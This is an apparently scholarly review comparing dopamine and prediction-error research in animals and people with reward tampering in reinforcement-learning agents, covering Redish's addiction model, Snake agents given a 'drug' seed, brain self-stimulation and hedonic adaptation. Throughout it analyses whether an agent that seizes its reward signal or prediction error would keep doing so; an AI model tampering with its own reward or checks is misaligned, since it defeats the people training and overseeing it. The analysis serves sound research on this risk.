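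Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, ran this test on rats that gave themselves cocaine. They used cue-induced reinstatement, which measures whether a cue makes an animal resume seeking a drug. The rats showed normal blocking with cocaine, contrary to Redish's prediction.

The result seems to be stronger evidence against a large D than against the floor itself. Suppose the tone and the light share a single prediction and each gains αδ per pairing. With D = 0.025, the light would gain 0.15 over 60 pairings, while a light with no tone to block it would reach about 0.96. A rat that learned a sixth as much about the blocked light could easily appear to show ordinary blocking. Redish chose D for a simulation rather than estimating it from rats, so nobody knows how much learning to expect in the experiment.

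An experiment by Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) largely avoids this problem. In *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine. The experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. With a floor, the remaining lever should gain value, since even a small dose produces a positive error. Without one, it should lose value as the rats learn that the dose has shrunk. These predictions differ in direction however small D is. In the numerical example, halving both R and D after 100 presses would raise V from 1.064 to 1.189 over the next 100 presses with a floor, and lower it towards 0.46 without one. The data did not fit the model, as Redish acknowledges in the 2021 review.

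### What survives of the model

Redish replies that most animals that take drugs don't become addicted. A minority keep seeking a drug even when it becomes very hard to get, and the model might describe only them. Redish bases this partly on *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* (Jaffe, Pham and colleagues, 2014), which also argues that cocaine was a poor choice for the blocking test. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine but inhibits the firing of the neurons that release it, whereas nicotine increases the brief bursts thought to carry prediction error.

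Jaffe and colleagues gave 134 rats either food or nicotine. For ten days, one cue either accompanied the reward or appeared separately from it. For the next four days, an added cue always accompanied the reward. The rats could then press a lever that turned on the added cue, and the experimenters recorded the share of all presses that went to this lever, with 0.5 meaning no preference. Food produced blocking, with a share of 0.59 if the original cue had already predicted the food and 0.69 if it had not. For nicotine, the corresponding shares were 0.57 and 0.55.

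This result supports Redish less than it first appears to, because the nicotine rats as a group showed no significant preference for the added cue in either condition. If rats learn little about a cue even when nothing blocks it, the experiment can't show whether blocking occurred. The difference between food and nicotine was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

The more favourable result comes from the seven rats that responded most to the original nicotine cue. Their average share was 0.91 for that cue and 0.74 for the added one, a drop that was not statistically significant. In eight comparable food rats, the drop from 0.92 to 0.66 was significant. But with seven animals, a sizeable drop can easily miss significance. Jaffe and colleagues had also selected these rats for extreme scores on the original cue, which makes the two cues hard to compare. Redish summarises the study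 as finding normal blocking for nicotine in most rats and none in the high responders. This is too favourable, since the nicotine group as a whole did not show blocking. The idea of a vulnerable minority is plausible, but this experiment supports it only weakly.

Redish also predicted, with more success, that a trained animal would show two dopamine surges, one at the cue that predicts the drug and one at the drug itself, because learning moves the ordinary error to the cue but leaves D in place. Keiflin and Janak report that cocaine keeps producing bursts of dopamine after rats have learned to expect it, whereas the response to expected food fades. Later work found both surges, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward learning. The floor requires a lasting surge, but such a surge doesn't show that the cue's value keeps rising. The cocaine bursts are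 also slow and spread out, so an animal may not learn about any particular event as precisely from them as it would from a brief error. And in rats whose drug intake escalated, the dopamine signals at the cue shrank.

Choice experiments are also hard to reconcile with the model. Redish notes that rats work harder for cocaine than for saccharin, a sweetener, when each successive reward requires more lever presses. Yet when Serge Ahmed's laboratory offered the two side by side, most rats chose saccharin. If cocaine had a single value that rose with every dose, rats should eventually favor it in both tests. Redish suggests that the two tests engage different decision-making systems in the brain, which value cocaine differently. If so, a value that keeps rising in one system need not control everything the animal does.

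The evidence therefore counts against the idea that cocaine generally produces a floor, though some animals may have one. The mathematics would still apply to any artificial learner whose update rule had a floor.

### Snake agents with a drug seed

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) started from Redish's model but left out the floor. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they trained Q-learning agents to play Snake, a game in which a snake moves around a grid and grows as it eats. The game ends when the snake hits a wall or itself, so a longer snake is harder to keep alive. Ordinary seeds gave a reward of 20 and added one cell to the snake. A "drug" seed gave k times as much reward and added u cells.

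Behzadan and colleagues counted a choice as addictive if the agent preferred the drug for its immediate reward even though the drug led to a less valuable state. They derived a condition that guarantees this preference, (k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀, where n is the width of the grid and L₀ is the snake's starting length. They also required k to be less than u, so that the drug gave less reward per cell of growth than an ordinary seed.

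The grid was 8×8, the snake started with four cells, and γ was 0.9. The agents trained in three settings:

- In the baseline, the drug had no effect (k = u = 0).
- A mild drug paid 1.5 times the normal reward and added four cells.
- A strong drug paid six times the normal reward and added eight cells.

The paper presents the strong drug as meeting both conditions, but the drug doesn't meet the guarantee's condition. The right-hand side is 64 − 4 = 60, while (6 − 1)/0.9 is only about 5.6. The drug would have to give more than 55 times the normal reward, and since k must be less than u, one bite would have to add more than 55 cells and nearly fill the grid. The condition is only sufficient, so a weaker drug could still produce addictive choices, but the experiment can't confirm the formula.

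Behzadan and colleagues repeated the training 20 times in each setting, for up to 22,000 iterations, and then ran 100 test games. The baseline agents scored best. Agents trained with either drug levelled off at lower scores. Those with the strong drug did better than those with the mild one, probably because each drug seed gave such a large reward. Both groups ate slightly more drug seeds than ordinary ones, but the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents may have got stuck in a mediocre policy, which more exploration could fix.

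The lower scores aren't clear evidence of addiction either. In the baseline, running into a drug seed did nothing, but in the other settings it made the snake four or eight cells longer. This made the game harder, so those agents would probably have scored worse even if they had tried to avoid the drug.

More important for tampering, the drug in this experiment acts through the reward, r. An ordinary Q-learning update can learn to predict the drug seed's reward of 120, so nothing forces the agents' value estimates to keep rising. The agents may still choose badly because they have learned too little about the danger of a long snake. A test of Redish's mechanism would set a minimum for the prediction error δ in the Q-learning update each time the snake ate a drug seed, and record the value estimates as well as the scores. Giving the drug seed a reward of zero would separate the effect of this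 minimum from the effect of the reward's size.

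## What animals and people do when stimulation or drugs drive dopamine

An animal with a stimulating electrode in its brain, or with free access to a drug, is the nearest living counterpart to the agents with levers. If short bursts of dopamine carry the TD error, δ, then an animal that forces those bursts has seized δ. If they don't, the animal may still resemble an agent that has seized its reward, but its behaviour is weak evidence about what happens when an agent seizes δ.

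### Does dopamine carry the prediction error?

The case for linking dopamine to TD learning began with recordings from single neurons in monkeys, which *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) matched to the theory. A monkey learned to reach for a lever when a small light came on, and got a drop of juice for it. Over several days, the bursts in most of its dopamine neurons moved from the juice to the light. If the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, firing dipped when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Nothing in the room marked that moment, so the monkey's brain must have stored when to expect the juice as well as whether to expect it.

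The TD model must track the time since the light came on to reproduce the dip. Schultz and colleagues gave the light a separate weight for each subsequent time step, so that the prediction could differ from one step to the next. They conceded that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents these intervals. Much of the present dispute is about how the model represents time.

Recordings can't show whether the bursts cause learning, but *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) tested this in the experiment described earlier, in which light-driven bursts overcame blocking. The effect was modest. It was clear on the first trial with the added cue alone, but the average over three such trials fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

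Their other experiment had a larger effect. Rats learned to expect sugar water after a sound, and then got plain water instead. Control rats soon lost interest. Rats whose dopamine neurons were stimulated to fire in bursts while they got the water kept coming to the port about as quickly as before. The next day, without stimulation, they still came sooner than the controls, but the difference in how long they stayed had disappeared. So the bursts probably changed what the rats had learned rather than just briefly exciting them.

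Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that an animal that receives a reward searches its memory for events that precede rewards more often than expected by chance, and that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core of mice in eleven tests for which this account and TD learning make different predictions.

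Mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. Under TD learning, their dopamine response should be strongest at the start and shrink slightly as they come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, it grew in every mouse and levelled off at a high level, although the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop. In another test, the delay between a tone and the sugar increased from 3 seconds to 9, which should have made the tone less valuable through discounting. The mice adjusted their licking to the new delay, but the dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly. When the sugar stopped altogether, the tone kept triggering dopamine well after the mice had stopped licking.

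*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) reports results that favour TD learning. Mice learned that an odour led to water three times out of four. Over five sessions, their dopamine response to the water fell and their response to the odour rose. The experimenters then gave some mice extra water without warning, and these mice's licking and dopamine responses to the odour both declined. Other mice got the same extra water after a different odour. They licked at the original odour as much as before, and their dopamine response to it fell less. Both groups drank the same amount, so thirst can't explain the difference, and the looking-back account in its published form can't explain it either.

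TD learning can explain this result, but only with a suitable representation of the time between trials. A version that kept perfect time throughout the task predicted the same decline in both groups. Neural networks that Qian and colleagues trained by TD learning developed a similar representation unaided, which partly answers the concern that they chose theirs to fit the data. On the opposing side, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that mice may treat several cues for one reward as alike. If some cue came before every drop of water, the general link between cues and water would then survive and protect the original odour's link with water.

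The newest challenge to TD learning concerns the speed of learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) paired a tone with sugar once a minute for some mice and once every ten minutes for others. The one-minute group needed 94 pairings on average before they licked in response to the tone, and the ten-minute group needed 8.8, so both took about an hour and a half. Dopamine responses to the tone emerged after 36 pairings in the one-minute group and 3.6 in the ten-minute group. In standard TD learning, the step size is a free parameter, and nothing makes it proportional to the time between rewards.

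A self-stimulating rat that presses 5,000 times an hour gets current every 0.72 seconds. If the rule extends to such short gaps, which Burke and colleagues did not test, the rat learns about an eightieth as much from each press as it would if it pressed once a minute. It would then learn no more per hour by pressing fast than by pressing slowly, and the rise in values from a forced error would depend on elapsed time rather than the number of presses.

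Researchers disagree about what this means for the theory. A commentary on Qian's experiment, *what dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), interprets it as reaffirming that dopamine signals TD errors. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) say the original account is probably too simple. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) call the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they expect the field to either greatly improve the TD account or drop it. They also note that dopamine neurons differ by where they project, and that the signals of many don't resemble prediction errors at all. The resemblance is clearest in neurons that project from the midbrain's ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens.

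The rival model also reproduces the classic findings, including blocking. The dispute is mostly about what the signal means and about tasks that the early experiments did not include. It seems safe to say that dopamine responses to a well-signalled natural reward usually shrink, and that forced bursts can change what an animal learns. It is less certain that a forced burst is equivalent to a δ that adds to a stored value.

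### Four ways for a response to fade

When people say that an animal or a person has "got used to" a reward, they may be describing any of at least four processes, which have different consequences for tampering.

| Process | Cause | What restores the response | Place in TD learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The agent has learned when the reward comes | A reward better than expected | δ shrinks, while r and the preference stay |
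| Waning with repetition | The same stimulus keeps recurring | A rest, a changed stimulus or an unrelated surprise | None, unless r itself falls |
| Drug tolerance | The body adapts, so a dose does less | A larger dose or time without the drug | None, unless r or the forced error falls |
| Satiety | The reward has met a bodily need | The need returns | None, unless r depends on the body |

TD learning explains only the fading that comes from prediction, and the lever example showed that this fading does not make the agent leave.

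Waning with repetition is habituation in the strict sense, and Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, argue that it affects every reward to some degree. Their clearest evidence comes from animals that work to switch on a light. The animals' responding drops markedly within a session, even though light can't fill them up as food does. Giving the light more often makes them respond less, the opposite of what happens with food and water. With food, experimenters can separate habituation from satiety by changing something that doesn't affect how full people are. People whose interest in one food has declined will work again for a new one, and they eat more while watching television.

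In TD terms, waning lowers the reward itself. Suppose the first press of the lever from the earlier example gives a reward of 10 and each later press gives 5% less than the one before, while honest work gives 1. The lever's reward falls below 1 after 45 presses. If rest restores it, the best policy is to alternate, pressing while the reward is high and working while it recovers. An agent with a single entry for the lever can't learn this policy, because its table doesn't record how recently it pressed. It would probably drift between pressing and working as its estimate of the lever's value rose and fell.

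Responses to strong stimulation might not habituate. Lloyd and colleagues list ten standard features of habituation, including that responses to very intense stimuli may not decline noticeably. They also argue that stimulant drugs, which raise dopamine, slow habituation to other rewards, especially those whose effect normally fades fast. An animal that tampers with its dopamine might therefore weaken the habituation that would otherwise have ended the tampering. The TD update has no corresponding mechanism.

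A dopamine response can fade without the animal learning to predict a reward. Kutlu (2022) found that new but neutral stimuli triggered dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice, and that the response declined as the mice got used to them, even though there was no reward to predict. Mice that were already familiar with a cue were slower to learn what it signalled, and raising or lowering their dopamine while they were getting used to the cue changed how much they learned afterwards.

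### Pressing for current

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported the experiments that gave wireheading its name. They had not set out to find a reward system, and the psychologist Neal Miller credited Olds with the wit to notice and exploit a completely unexpected outcome (quoted in the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs*, 1999).

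Some of Olds's rats pressed a lever for electrical brain stimulation for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to a textbook caption, Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*. *Brain stimulation and reward* (1979), a review of the first 25 years, describes self-stimulation as robust, easy to reproduce in many parts of the brain, and sometimes continued to exhaustion, and lists humans among the animals that do it. Schultz and colleagues note in passing that rats often choose the stimulation over food and sex.

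So tampering of this kind can persist for a long time, which defenders of the boredom argument would not expect, whether they appeal to prediction or to waning. But not every animal presses like that, and some of the variation may come from the surgery. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (1958) describes some sites where current attracts animals and others where it repels them. Two rats may differ in how persistently they press the lever just because their electrodes are in slightly different places, and an electrode excites whatever cells lie near its tip, not only dopamine neurons.

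The rate of pressing is a poor measure of whether the attraction grows at a fixed current, because a rat already pressing at full speed can't press faster even if the current's value doubles. A better measure would be the most food the rat will give up for the current. Suppose that in the first week it gives up three food pellets for a minute of current, but not four. With a seized reward, this limit should settle once the rat has learned what the current and the pellets are worth. If the current also kept δ above a positive minimum, the limit should keep rising for as long as the experiment lasts. Waning or tolerance would lower it.

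The experimenter would have to keep the rat's hunger constant, because hunger can change how rewarding the current is as well as how much a pellet is worth. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reported that current that made rats eat was always rewarding too, and that depriving the rats of food often made them press much more for current through electrodes in the same areas. Neither the current nor what the rats had learned about it had changed, so the reward was stronger because their bodies had changed.

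### Does a forced burst act as a reward or as a lesson?

Light-driven stimulation can excite dopamine neurons without exciting their neighbours, so it tests the effect of a dopamine burst more cleanly. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that animals will press levers and poke their noses into holes for this stimulation, and that they prefer places where they received it. The review also describes monkeys that saw one picture before juice and another before juice plus a stimulated dopamine burst. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, they came to prefer the picture paired with the burst.

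That preference is consistent with both a seized reward and an error that the animal adds to a stored value. The earlier calculation without a floor gave the same answer for both, because a constant extra D affects learning in the same way as a small addition to r.

In a control experiment, Steinberg and colleagues let rats drink two equally liked flavours of sugar water and stimulated their dopamine neurons during one of them. The rats' preference did not change, although they found the stimulation itself reinforcing. The experimenters concluded that the bursts had not made the sugar more rewarding, so the learning in the blocking test must have come from a false error. But the result is also hard to reconcile with a false TD error. If the bursts had taught the rats to value whatever came just before them, the rats should have come to value the flavour paired with the stimulation.

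*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which rats received forced dopamine bursts while they learned which events followed which, sometimes with a reward involved and sometimes without. The rats linked the cues before the bursts to the events that came next, but the cues did not acquire value. On this view, a burst helps an animal learn what follows a cue, and the cue becomes attractive only if what follows is attractive. An animal that could trigger these bursts itself would learn more about its surroundings, but the bursts wouldn't, by themselves, make it want to trigger them again.

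Animals may press for dopamine stimulation partly because of how hard experimenters drive the neurons. Steinberg and colleagues used 20 pulses a second for one to three seconds at a time, and a faster or longer train could plausibly turn a teaching signal into something the animal seeks for its own sake. An experimenter could test this by varying only the frequency and measuring, in the same animals, both how much the stimulation teaches and how much they seek it. In *Heretical thoughts about the role of phasic dopamine signaling in learning*, the summary of a talk, Shizgal (2018) states that new findings on self-stimulation in rats are hard to square with the idea that dopamine bursts cause learning by acting as prediction errors. The summary gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

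It is uncertain whether the dopamine burst acts as a reward or as an error signal that updates learned values, and this matters for the comparison with artificial agents. If it acts as a reward, an animal pressing the lever controls its own reward signal, r, and TD learning predicts a lasting preference for the lever and a learned value that levels off. If it acts as an error signal, the learned value could keep growing, as in Redish's runaway case, but only if something also stops the brain from cancelling that signal.

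### Drugs: steady levels and rising ones

Manu (2025), in *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, describes experiments by Norman and Tsibulsky in which rats gave themselves cocaine. The rats sought the drug only while its concentration in the body lay between two thresholds. They did not start when it was below the lower threshold, and they stopped for a while when it rose above the upper one. They waited longer between doses when each dose was larger.

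Suppose a rat keeps the drug near 10 units and its body clears a fifth of whatever is there each hour. It has to replace 2 units an hour, which takes two doses of 1 unit or one dose of 2, so it waits longer between larger doses. TD learning concerns which action is worth more, and a rat that waits between large doses may still prefer them to small ones. The longer waits are therefore not enough to reject reinforcement learning models, although Manu takes them as evidence against such models because the models predict faster responding for larger rewards. The waits do rule out a reward that stays the same whenever the animal presses, such as the 10 that the lever always gave.

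A rat that defends a steady drug level can still escalate its intake. If its set point rises from 10 units to 20, its body clears 4 units an hour instead of 2, so it needs four small doses an hour where two used to be enough. Its intake doubles and then holds steady. If the set point kept rising, intake would keep growing, even if every prediction error were zero.

This differs from Redish's explanation, in which the learned value of the drug climbs with each dose. A shifted set point should mainly affect how much an animal takes when the drug is easy to get, while a rising learned value should affect what the animal gives up for it. In the research that Keiflin and Janak reviewed, cue-triggered dopamine release shrank in rats whose intake had escalated. This is hard to reconcile with a rising learned value if dopamine at the cue reflects how much reward the animal expects, and easier to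 reconcile with a change in the body.

Choice experiments are also evidence against a value that rises without limit. The rats that chose saccharin over cocaine are one example, and Manu reports that rats also consistently chose the company of another rat over methamphetamine or heroin, even after extended use or a period of abstinence.

*Potential Vulnerabilities of Neuronal Reward, Risk, and Decision Mechanisms to Addictive Drugs* (Schultz, 2011) suggests that drugs distort the error in a more moderate way, by enlarging positive errors and blunting negative ones. Addictive drugs strengthen the inputs that excite dopamine neurons, and stimulants also slow the removal of released dopamine. A raised background level of dopamine fills in the dips that signal negative errors. Schultz expects the learned value to climb past the value of the reward itself until saturation in the brain limits it.

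Enlarging positive errors and blunting negative ones is not enough to make V grow without limit. Under the simple rule that moves V by a fraction of r − V, a constant reward of 1 still brings V to 1 and no higher, because the error there is zero and magnifying it changes nothing. If the reward is 0 or 2 with equal odds, making positive errors 50% larger and halving negative ones makes V settle at 1.5 instead of 1. The agent then overestimates its average reward, but V cannot pass 2.

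The agent's value estimate, V, can exceed the largest reward only if there are positive prediction errors that no reward caused. Schultz suggests that some drugs could produce such errors by letting random inputs set off dopamine neurons when no reward is present. Suppose these false bursts add 0.02 to the error on an average trial, and the reward, r, is always 1. With normal negative errors, V settles at 1.02. If the drug cuts negative errors to a tenth of their size, V settles at 1.2, and if it removes them altogether, V keeps rising. The effect of seizing the prediction error therefore depends on how much negative error remains, and values rise without limit only when none is left to offset the false positive errors.

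### Wanting without liking

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) builds on a theory that distinguishes liking, the pleasure of receiving a reward, from wanting, the pull that a reward or a cue for it exerts on a person or animal. Repeated drug use can leave the dopamine system over-excitable for a long time, a change known as sensitisation. Wanting then grows while liking stays the same or fades. On this theory, someone can relapse long after withdrawal has ended, without enjoying the drug much or expecting to.

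An earlier proposal equated wanting with the learned value V. Zhang and colleagues object that V changes only through experience, whereas wanting can change at once. In their best example, an animal learns that a cue comes before an unpleasantly strong salty taste, and gives the cue a negative value. If the animal then runs short of salt for the first time in its life, the cue can become attractive before it has tasted any salt in that condition. The animal has had no reward or prediction error from which to learn this.

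Their model keeps a cue's learned value fixed and adjusts the cue's pull at the moment of use, through a factor κ that depends on the state of the body. At κ = 1 it reduces to ordinary TD learning. In the simplest version, the pull is κ times the learned value, so a cue with a value of 1.25 has a pull of 2.5 when κ is 2. Multiplying by κ can't make an unpleasant cue attractive, so for cases like salt the model adds log κ instead. If log κ is 2, a learned value of −1.25 becomes a pull of +0.75.

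Sensitisation amounts to a rise in κ caused by drug use. In the lever example, learning ended with the lever worth 100 and work worth 91. If κ for the lever rose to 1.5, its pull would be 150, and the gap would widen from 9 to 59 with every prediction error still at zero. To an observer, this would look much like a seized prediction error. But a runaway value builds up dose by dose and stays in memory, while the effect of κ can come and go with bodily states such as intoxication or appetite. Because sensitisation itself lasts, an experimenter would have to look at these quicker changes to tell the two apart.

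Some evidence from people fits the distinction. Manu's review reports that craving is among the most consistent predictors of relapse, but that the desire to feel a drug's effects predicts it poorly. Craving also tends to outlast physical dependence. When people with severe dependence choose between a drug and something else, they still respond to the size of a reward, its delay and the effort it takes. Many recover without treatment. Manu concludes that addiction is a biased choice and not a loss of control. The more relevant point for tampering is that people can feel a strong pull toward one option and still compare it with others, like an agent that prefers 100 to 91 but would take 110.

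How much a person enjoys a drug is therefore a poor predictor of whether they will keep taking it. Whether reported well-being is related to prediction error is a separate question.

### Seized reward, seized error or a changing body

Steady lever pressing for brain stimulation looks most like the behavior of an agent that has seized control of its reward. The animal keeps pressing after the outcome has become fully predictable, as an agent whose value estimate had settled at 100 would, so a permanent prediction error isn't needed to explain the behavior. Rats' preference for company over heroin also fits this explanation if they value company more.

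The best evidence that stimulation can seize the prediction error comes from experiments in which animals learn something they would not have learned from the true outcome. The clearest example is the rats that kept hurrying to the port for plain water. As with the blocking experiment, though, stimulation would produce the same result if it only added an extra error that the brain later cancels.

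Several findings depend on changes in the body that ordinary TD learning leaves out. Hunger makes animals seek the same stimulation current more strongly, and rats pause their cocaine intake once they have had enough. Abstinence is an even clearer example. Manu describes work by Grimm and colleagues in which rats sought a drug more strongly the longer they went without it, an effect known as the incubation of craving. A TD agent kept away from its lever would not update its value estimate, so it would seek the reward no more strongly after a month than after a day. Incubation is also hard to reconcile with the two-threshold account, under which rats with no drug in their bodies should be below the level at which seeking starts.

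Escalation in animals seems to come mostly from these bodily changes, either because the level of the drug that the animal tries to maintain shifts or because sensitisation makes the animal want the drug more. An artificial learner that receives a fixed number from its tampered reward channel has neither mechanism, unless its designer builds one in or the reward comes to depend on the agent's own past use. Studies in which rats take more cocaine each week, or pause when they have had enough, are therefore weak evidence about whether a TD agent would seek ever larger rewards or stop.

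## Hedonic adaptation and the idea that satisfaction is prediction error

The boredom argument gets some of its appeal from everyday experience. People who come into money are delighted for a while and then, on a popular view, feel much as they did before. If satisfaction always worked like this, an agent that took control of its reward would soon be no more satisfied than one that worked honestly. The analogy depends on how completely people adapt and on whether they adapt because their prediction errors fade.

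### The treadmill and the lottery winners

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed that good and bad events change people's happiness only briefly before it returns to neutral. *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) describes the theory as one in which emotions adjust to circumstances much as the nose stops noticing a smell. The theory is called the "hedonic treadmill" because people keep chasing happiness without getting any closer to it. They expect each new goal to bring lasting happiness and fail to foresee that they will get used to that too.

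In the original theory, people keep striving because they forecast their own feelings badly. A Q-learning agent estimates the reward it will collect, not how it will feel, and that estimate turns out to be right as long as the lever works.

The most famous evidence for the treadmill is from 1978. *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman) compared 22 winners of large lottery prizes with 22 controls and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were not happier than the controls, and they took significantly less pleasure in mundane events. The proposed explanation combined contrast, which makes ordinary pleasures seem smaller next to the thrill of winning, with habituation, which makes the new pleasures that money buys wear off.

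The study is weak by modern standards. Kim and Oswald (2019), in *Happy lottery winners and LT bias*, point out that it questioned people only once, so it could not observe adaptation. More of the winners than of the controls had no educational qualifications (32% against 18%), and the analysis did not adjust for this. Kim and Oswald also suspect that the winners who agreed to an interview were unusually happy to talk. With only 22 people in each group, a true gain of half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ from one another) would reach statistical significance only about one time in three, so the failure to find a difference is poor evidence that there was none.

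The accident victims were significantly less happy than the controls, which contradicts the popular version of the story. Diener and colleagues recalculated the gap from the original data and found it was about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large.

### How completely people adapt

Panel studies, which question the same people year after year, are a much better test. Diener and colleagues used them to revise the theory. Most people's baseline is not neutral, since 80% of respondents in the World Values Survey called themselves very or quite happy. Baselines differ between people, partly for inborn reasons, and can change. Over 17 years of a German panel, 24% of people had significantly different satisfaction in the last five years than in the first five, and 9% had changed by about two standard deviations or more.

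How far people adapt depends heavily on the event. Germans who married became more satisfied briefly, then returned to their earlier level. Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover, and not quite fully. Divorce and layoffs left lasting changes. Disability had an especially large effect. People with a certified disability of 100% were 1.20 standard deviations less satisfied with their lives than before. Disabled people who were followed for an average of seven years after onset showed very little sign of recovery.

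In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion from twenty waves of the German panel. People appeared to adapt fully to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and layoff, but only slightly to unemployment. Layoff and unemployment probably differ because many people who lose a job find another. The disagreement over divorce may come from the choice of baseline. A failing marriage can lower satisfaction well before the divorce, so the apparent recovery depends on which earlier years the researcher treats as normal.

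Recent summaries still disagree about individual events. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* (June 2026) reports full adaptation to some large shocks but lasting changes after unemployment and marriage. *Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics* (July 2026) suggests that people gradually recover from events they did not help to cause, whereas job loss and divorce may lower satisfaction for longer. Disability doesn't fit this pattern well, since many people become disabled through no action of their own and their satisfaction still doesn't recover.

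*Mapping Life Satisfaction Over the First Years of Cohabitation Among Former Singles*, a 2025 analysis of British and German data, found no consistent gain in satisfaction from marrying beyond the effect of finding a partner and moving in together. Those who married were more satisfied one year after moving in, by 0.23 standard deviations, but not at the other times measured. This may explain part of the confusion about marriage. If most of the benefit comes from living together, a baseline taken in the year before the wedding will already include it, and the couple will seem to have adapted completely.

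The lottery evidence has also changed. Kim and Oswald argue that many later studies underestimated the benefit of winning because they ignored spending on tickets, which can cancel out a prize. In their survey of 5,626 people in Singapore, lottery players spent an average of S$1,687 a year and won S$353. Larger winnings went with greater life satisfaction, but this relation was detectable only after Kim and Oswald adjusted for spending. In the adjusted regression, a prize ten times larger corresponds to an increase of less than a hundredth of a point on a five-point scale, though they describe the improvement as substantial. The survey also covered only wins in the previous twelve months, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts.

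Other data cover a longer period after the win. Oswald and Winkelmann's *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction* found that, in a German panel, winning raised satisfaction with income and with life, especially after big wins. Kim and Oswald cite a Swedish study by Lindqvist and colleagues that linked wins to better psychological well-being later on. They also cite a Dutch study that found no significant effect on happiness.

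In some of these studies, which have small samples, winners' wellbeing improved only after a delay, whereas the hedonic treadmill predicts an early gain that fades. Among 198 German winners, those who won at least €3,633 were less satisfied with life than smaller winners about six and eighteen months after the win, but more satisfied in the third year, according to the World Database of Happiness's *Study Oswald & Winkelmann (2008)*. British winners of medium-sized prizes showed no benefit in the first year but had better mental health after two years.

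The table gives a rough summary for life satisfaction.

| Change | How far people return to their earlier level |
|---|---|
| Marriage | Fully in several analyses, though some researchers find lasting change |
| Birth of a child | Fully, in the German panel |
| Death of a spouse | Nearly or fully, over several years |
| Divorce | Disputed |
| Unemployment | Only slightly |
| Severe disability | Very little over seven years |
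| Large lottery win | Often still more satisfied after two or three years, but results vary |

Unemployment and disability are the most useful cases for judging whether satisfaction is prediction error. Someone who has been out of work for two years knows what a day without work is like, so the prediction error for an ordinary day should be close to zero. If reported life satisfaction measured that error, it would have returned to baseline. Unemployed people may keep expecting a job and being disappointed, which would keep the error negative, but that explanation seems less plausible for people who have lived with a disability for seven years.

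Comparisons between countries also suggest that life satisfaction depends a good deal on how well things are going, as well as on whether they are going better than expected. Around 2000, average life satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.85 in Canada and 4.65 in Russia. Diener and colleagues report that a nation's level of wealth strongly predicts its people's well-being, while changes in wealth have inconsistent effects. A measure based on prediction error should show roughly the opposite pattern, because people who have always lived in a rich country expect what it provides. Countries differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the panels.

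### Mood in a gambling game

Momentary mood behaves differently. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people in a brain scanner make 150 choices between a certain sum and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. The following formula fitted the ratings well:

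happiness = w₀ + Σ fᵏ (w₁ × certain reward + w₂ × expected value of the gamble + w₃ × prediction error)

The sum runs over past trials, and k is the number of trials since each one. The forgetting factor f averaged 0.61, so £1 received five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of £1 received just now. The prediction error here is the outcome of the gamble minus its average outcome. If the person chose the certain amount, the two gamble terms are zero.

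Daswani and Leike, who later reanalysed data from this research, give the weights as 0.52 for certain rewards, 0.35 for expected value and 0.8 for prediction error. Suppose we apply these weights per pound to a gamble between £2 and nothing, which has an expected value of £1. Winning adds 0.35 + 0.8 = 1.15 to happiness, and losing subtracts 0.45. If the gamble is instead between nothing and a loss of £2, ending up with nothing adds 0.45, so the same outcome can raise or lower happiness depending on the alternative.

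An extra experiment separated expectations from outcomes by hiding the results of half the gambles. People were happier after choosing a gamble with a higher expected value even if they never learned how it turned out. When they did see the result, a higher expectation made the same result less pleasing. These findings are better evidence for the role of expectations than the model's overall fit. A model that used the gamble's reward instead of its prediction error fit only slightly worse (a median r² of 0.39 against 0.43).

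Rutledge and colleagues then put a shorter version of the game on smartphones, where 18,420 people played for points and gave more than 200,000 ratings. All three weights were again positive, and prediction error mattered more than expected value. As in the laboratory, players' earnings rose over the game but their average happiness didn't.

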